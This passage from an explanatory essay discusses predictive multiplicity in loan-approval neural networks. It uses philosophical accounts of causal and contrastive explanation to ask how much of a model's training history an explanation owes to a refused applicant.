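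Even so, the 78 models gave very different weights to the same factors, so a true explanation of one model's decision could be false of another's. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that on small datasets, including a standard set of German loans, retraining a model with a different random seed generally changed its SHAP explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. Models that make the same yes-or-no predictions can also estimate very different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two such models that put one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. A lender that charges more for risky loans would offer that person very different interest rates depending on which model it used.

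### What to tell someone on the borderline

Suppose our lender trains 20 networks on the same 200,000 loans, with different random starting numbers. They are equally accurate, but 12 refuse our applicant and 8 approve. By the formula above, two networks picked at random agree about the applicant only 49% of the time.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a split sets a minimum for the error rate. If the applicant's details warrant a refusal, the 8 networks that approved are wrong, and if they warrant approval, the 12 that refused are wrong. Either way, at least 40% of the networks are wrong about this person. If the lender has no independent reason to trust the network it happens to use, it should accept that the chance of a mistake is at least about 40%. The estimate is rough with only 20 networks, and it assumes that the details on the application are correct. Freiesleben and colleagues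 want lenders to tell applicants about splits like this, measured on networks drawn at random rather than chosen with the applicant in mind.

The lender needs the training data to make this comparison, but the applicant doesn't need it to understand the result. The lender can write in a letter, "Twelve of 20 equally accurate versions of our system refused your application." From this the applicant can learn that the refusal was partly a matter of luck, which they couldn't learn from the missed payment alone.

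The applicant may then ask why the lender chose a network that refused them. Black and colleagues argue that the lender can't justify the choice by accuracy when other networks are just as accurate. US credit law doesn't require the lender to justify it at all, unless the applicant can point to a discriminatory effect. Black and colleagues recommend that developers write down what they want from a model besides accuracy, and why, and consider only models that meet these requirements. If several do, the developer could combine their predictions. This would give the lender a better answer, but it may not remove the problem, since *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites earlier work in which multiplicity in deep networks persisted despite such requirements.

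Multiplicity also has an advantage for applicants, because someone wrongly refused by one bank's model may be accepted by another's. If every lender used the same model, that person would be refused everywhere.

### How much history an explanation needs

If a faithful explanation had to include everything that produced the parameters, it would have to include the random starting numbers as well as the data. It would also have to include the causes of the data. For example, borrowers in one town might have defaulted because a factory closed, and the factory might have closed because its customers went elsewhere. No explanation of an ordinary event, such as a house fire, would meet this standard.

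In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that together bring it about, and that we single out one condition as the cause to suit our purposes. Later writers call this causal selection and have looked for the principles behind it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observe that we blame a fire on a dropped cigarette and not on the oxygen in the air, because oxygen is normally there. But in a laboratory that keeps oxygen out, we would blame the fire on an oxygen leak.

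In "Causal Explanation" (1986), David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That information can be partial, and how much is enough depends on what the person asking wants to know. On this view, premise 1 could require a faithful explanation to give either some of what produced the decision or all of it. If some is enough, an explanation can cite just the missed payment, and the conclusion doesn't follow. If all of it is required, the conclusion follows, but the premise would rule out every explanation anyone has ever given.

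Lewis's view is so permissive that it would also allow a lender to say that the refusal happened because the applicant applied. Peter Lipton's "Contrastive Explanation" (1990) offers a way to rule this out. Lipton argued that we usually ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, and that a good answer cites a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. In one of his examples, Jones has paresis, a late effect of syphilis that only a minority of people with the disease develop. Syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith has paresis, because Smith never had syphilis, but it doesn't explain why Jones rather than Doe has it, because Doe had syphilis too.

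For our applicant, the relevance of the data depends on the contrast:

- *Why did the lender refuse me and approve my neighbour?* The neighbour has the same income but no missed payment. The same network, trained on the same loans, made both decisions, so the data can't be the difference.
- *Why did this lender refuse me when another approved me?* The application was the same, so the difference lies with the lenders. It may be their data, their thresholds or their choice of inputs.
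- *Why did I get a network that refuses me when others trained on the same loans approve me?* Only the random starting numbers differ. The lender can name them, but they give no reason why anyone should prefer one network to another.

A lender could exploit this by answering whichever contrast is most convenient, so the applicant should choose the contrast. The sceptic's worry is also partly right. Training data are usually like the oxygen in the air, and a letter can leave them out. In the cases of the miscoded pilot and the factory town, the data are more like the leak in the laboratory. The applicant can't tell which situation they are in, so the lender can treat its data as background only if it has checked them.

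Applicants don't need the training data to know which other cases an explanation applies to. The extra knowledge that Günther and colleagues found necessary is that the model is simple or stable, which is a fact about the model. Even if repayment rises smoothly with income in the training records, a network trained on them may still change its output abruptly between the recorded incomes.

### The loan applicant's four questions

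| Question | What the lender needs to answer it | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | The application and a few reruns of the network | None, unless the model stores its records |
| Why does the network weigh the features this way? | Counts from the relevant loans, a record of the developers' choices, perhaps retraining | Some |
| Is the weighing warranted? | Test results for borrowers outside the training data, and an argument about fairness | Some, where test results are lacking |
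| Did the lender treat others alike? | Its decisions about other applicants | None |

The division isn't exact, especially for the question of whether the weighing is warranted. The obvious test is whether people like our applicant repay, but the lender gets no new results for people it refuses. It can look at loans made before it used the network, which are probably the ones it used for training. Or it can approve a small random selection of people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. If it lends to 100 of them and 90 repay, it has learned something it couldn't have learned from any description of the old data, at the cost of up to ten bad loans. The figure still doesn't settle whether it would have been fair to refuse the 90 who repaid.

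To find out whether a lender treats similar applicants alike, someone has to compare its decisions on current applicants, which the old loans don't record. Suppose the lender's network refuses our applicant in March. In April the lender retrains it on the same loans with new random starting numbers, and in May it approves someone with an identical application. Both decisions may come with a faithful explanation, but our applicant would learn about the change only if somebody compared the two applications.
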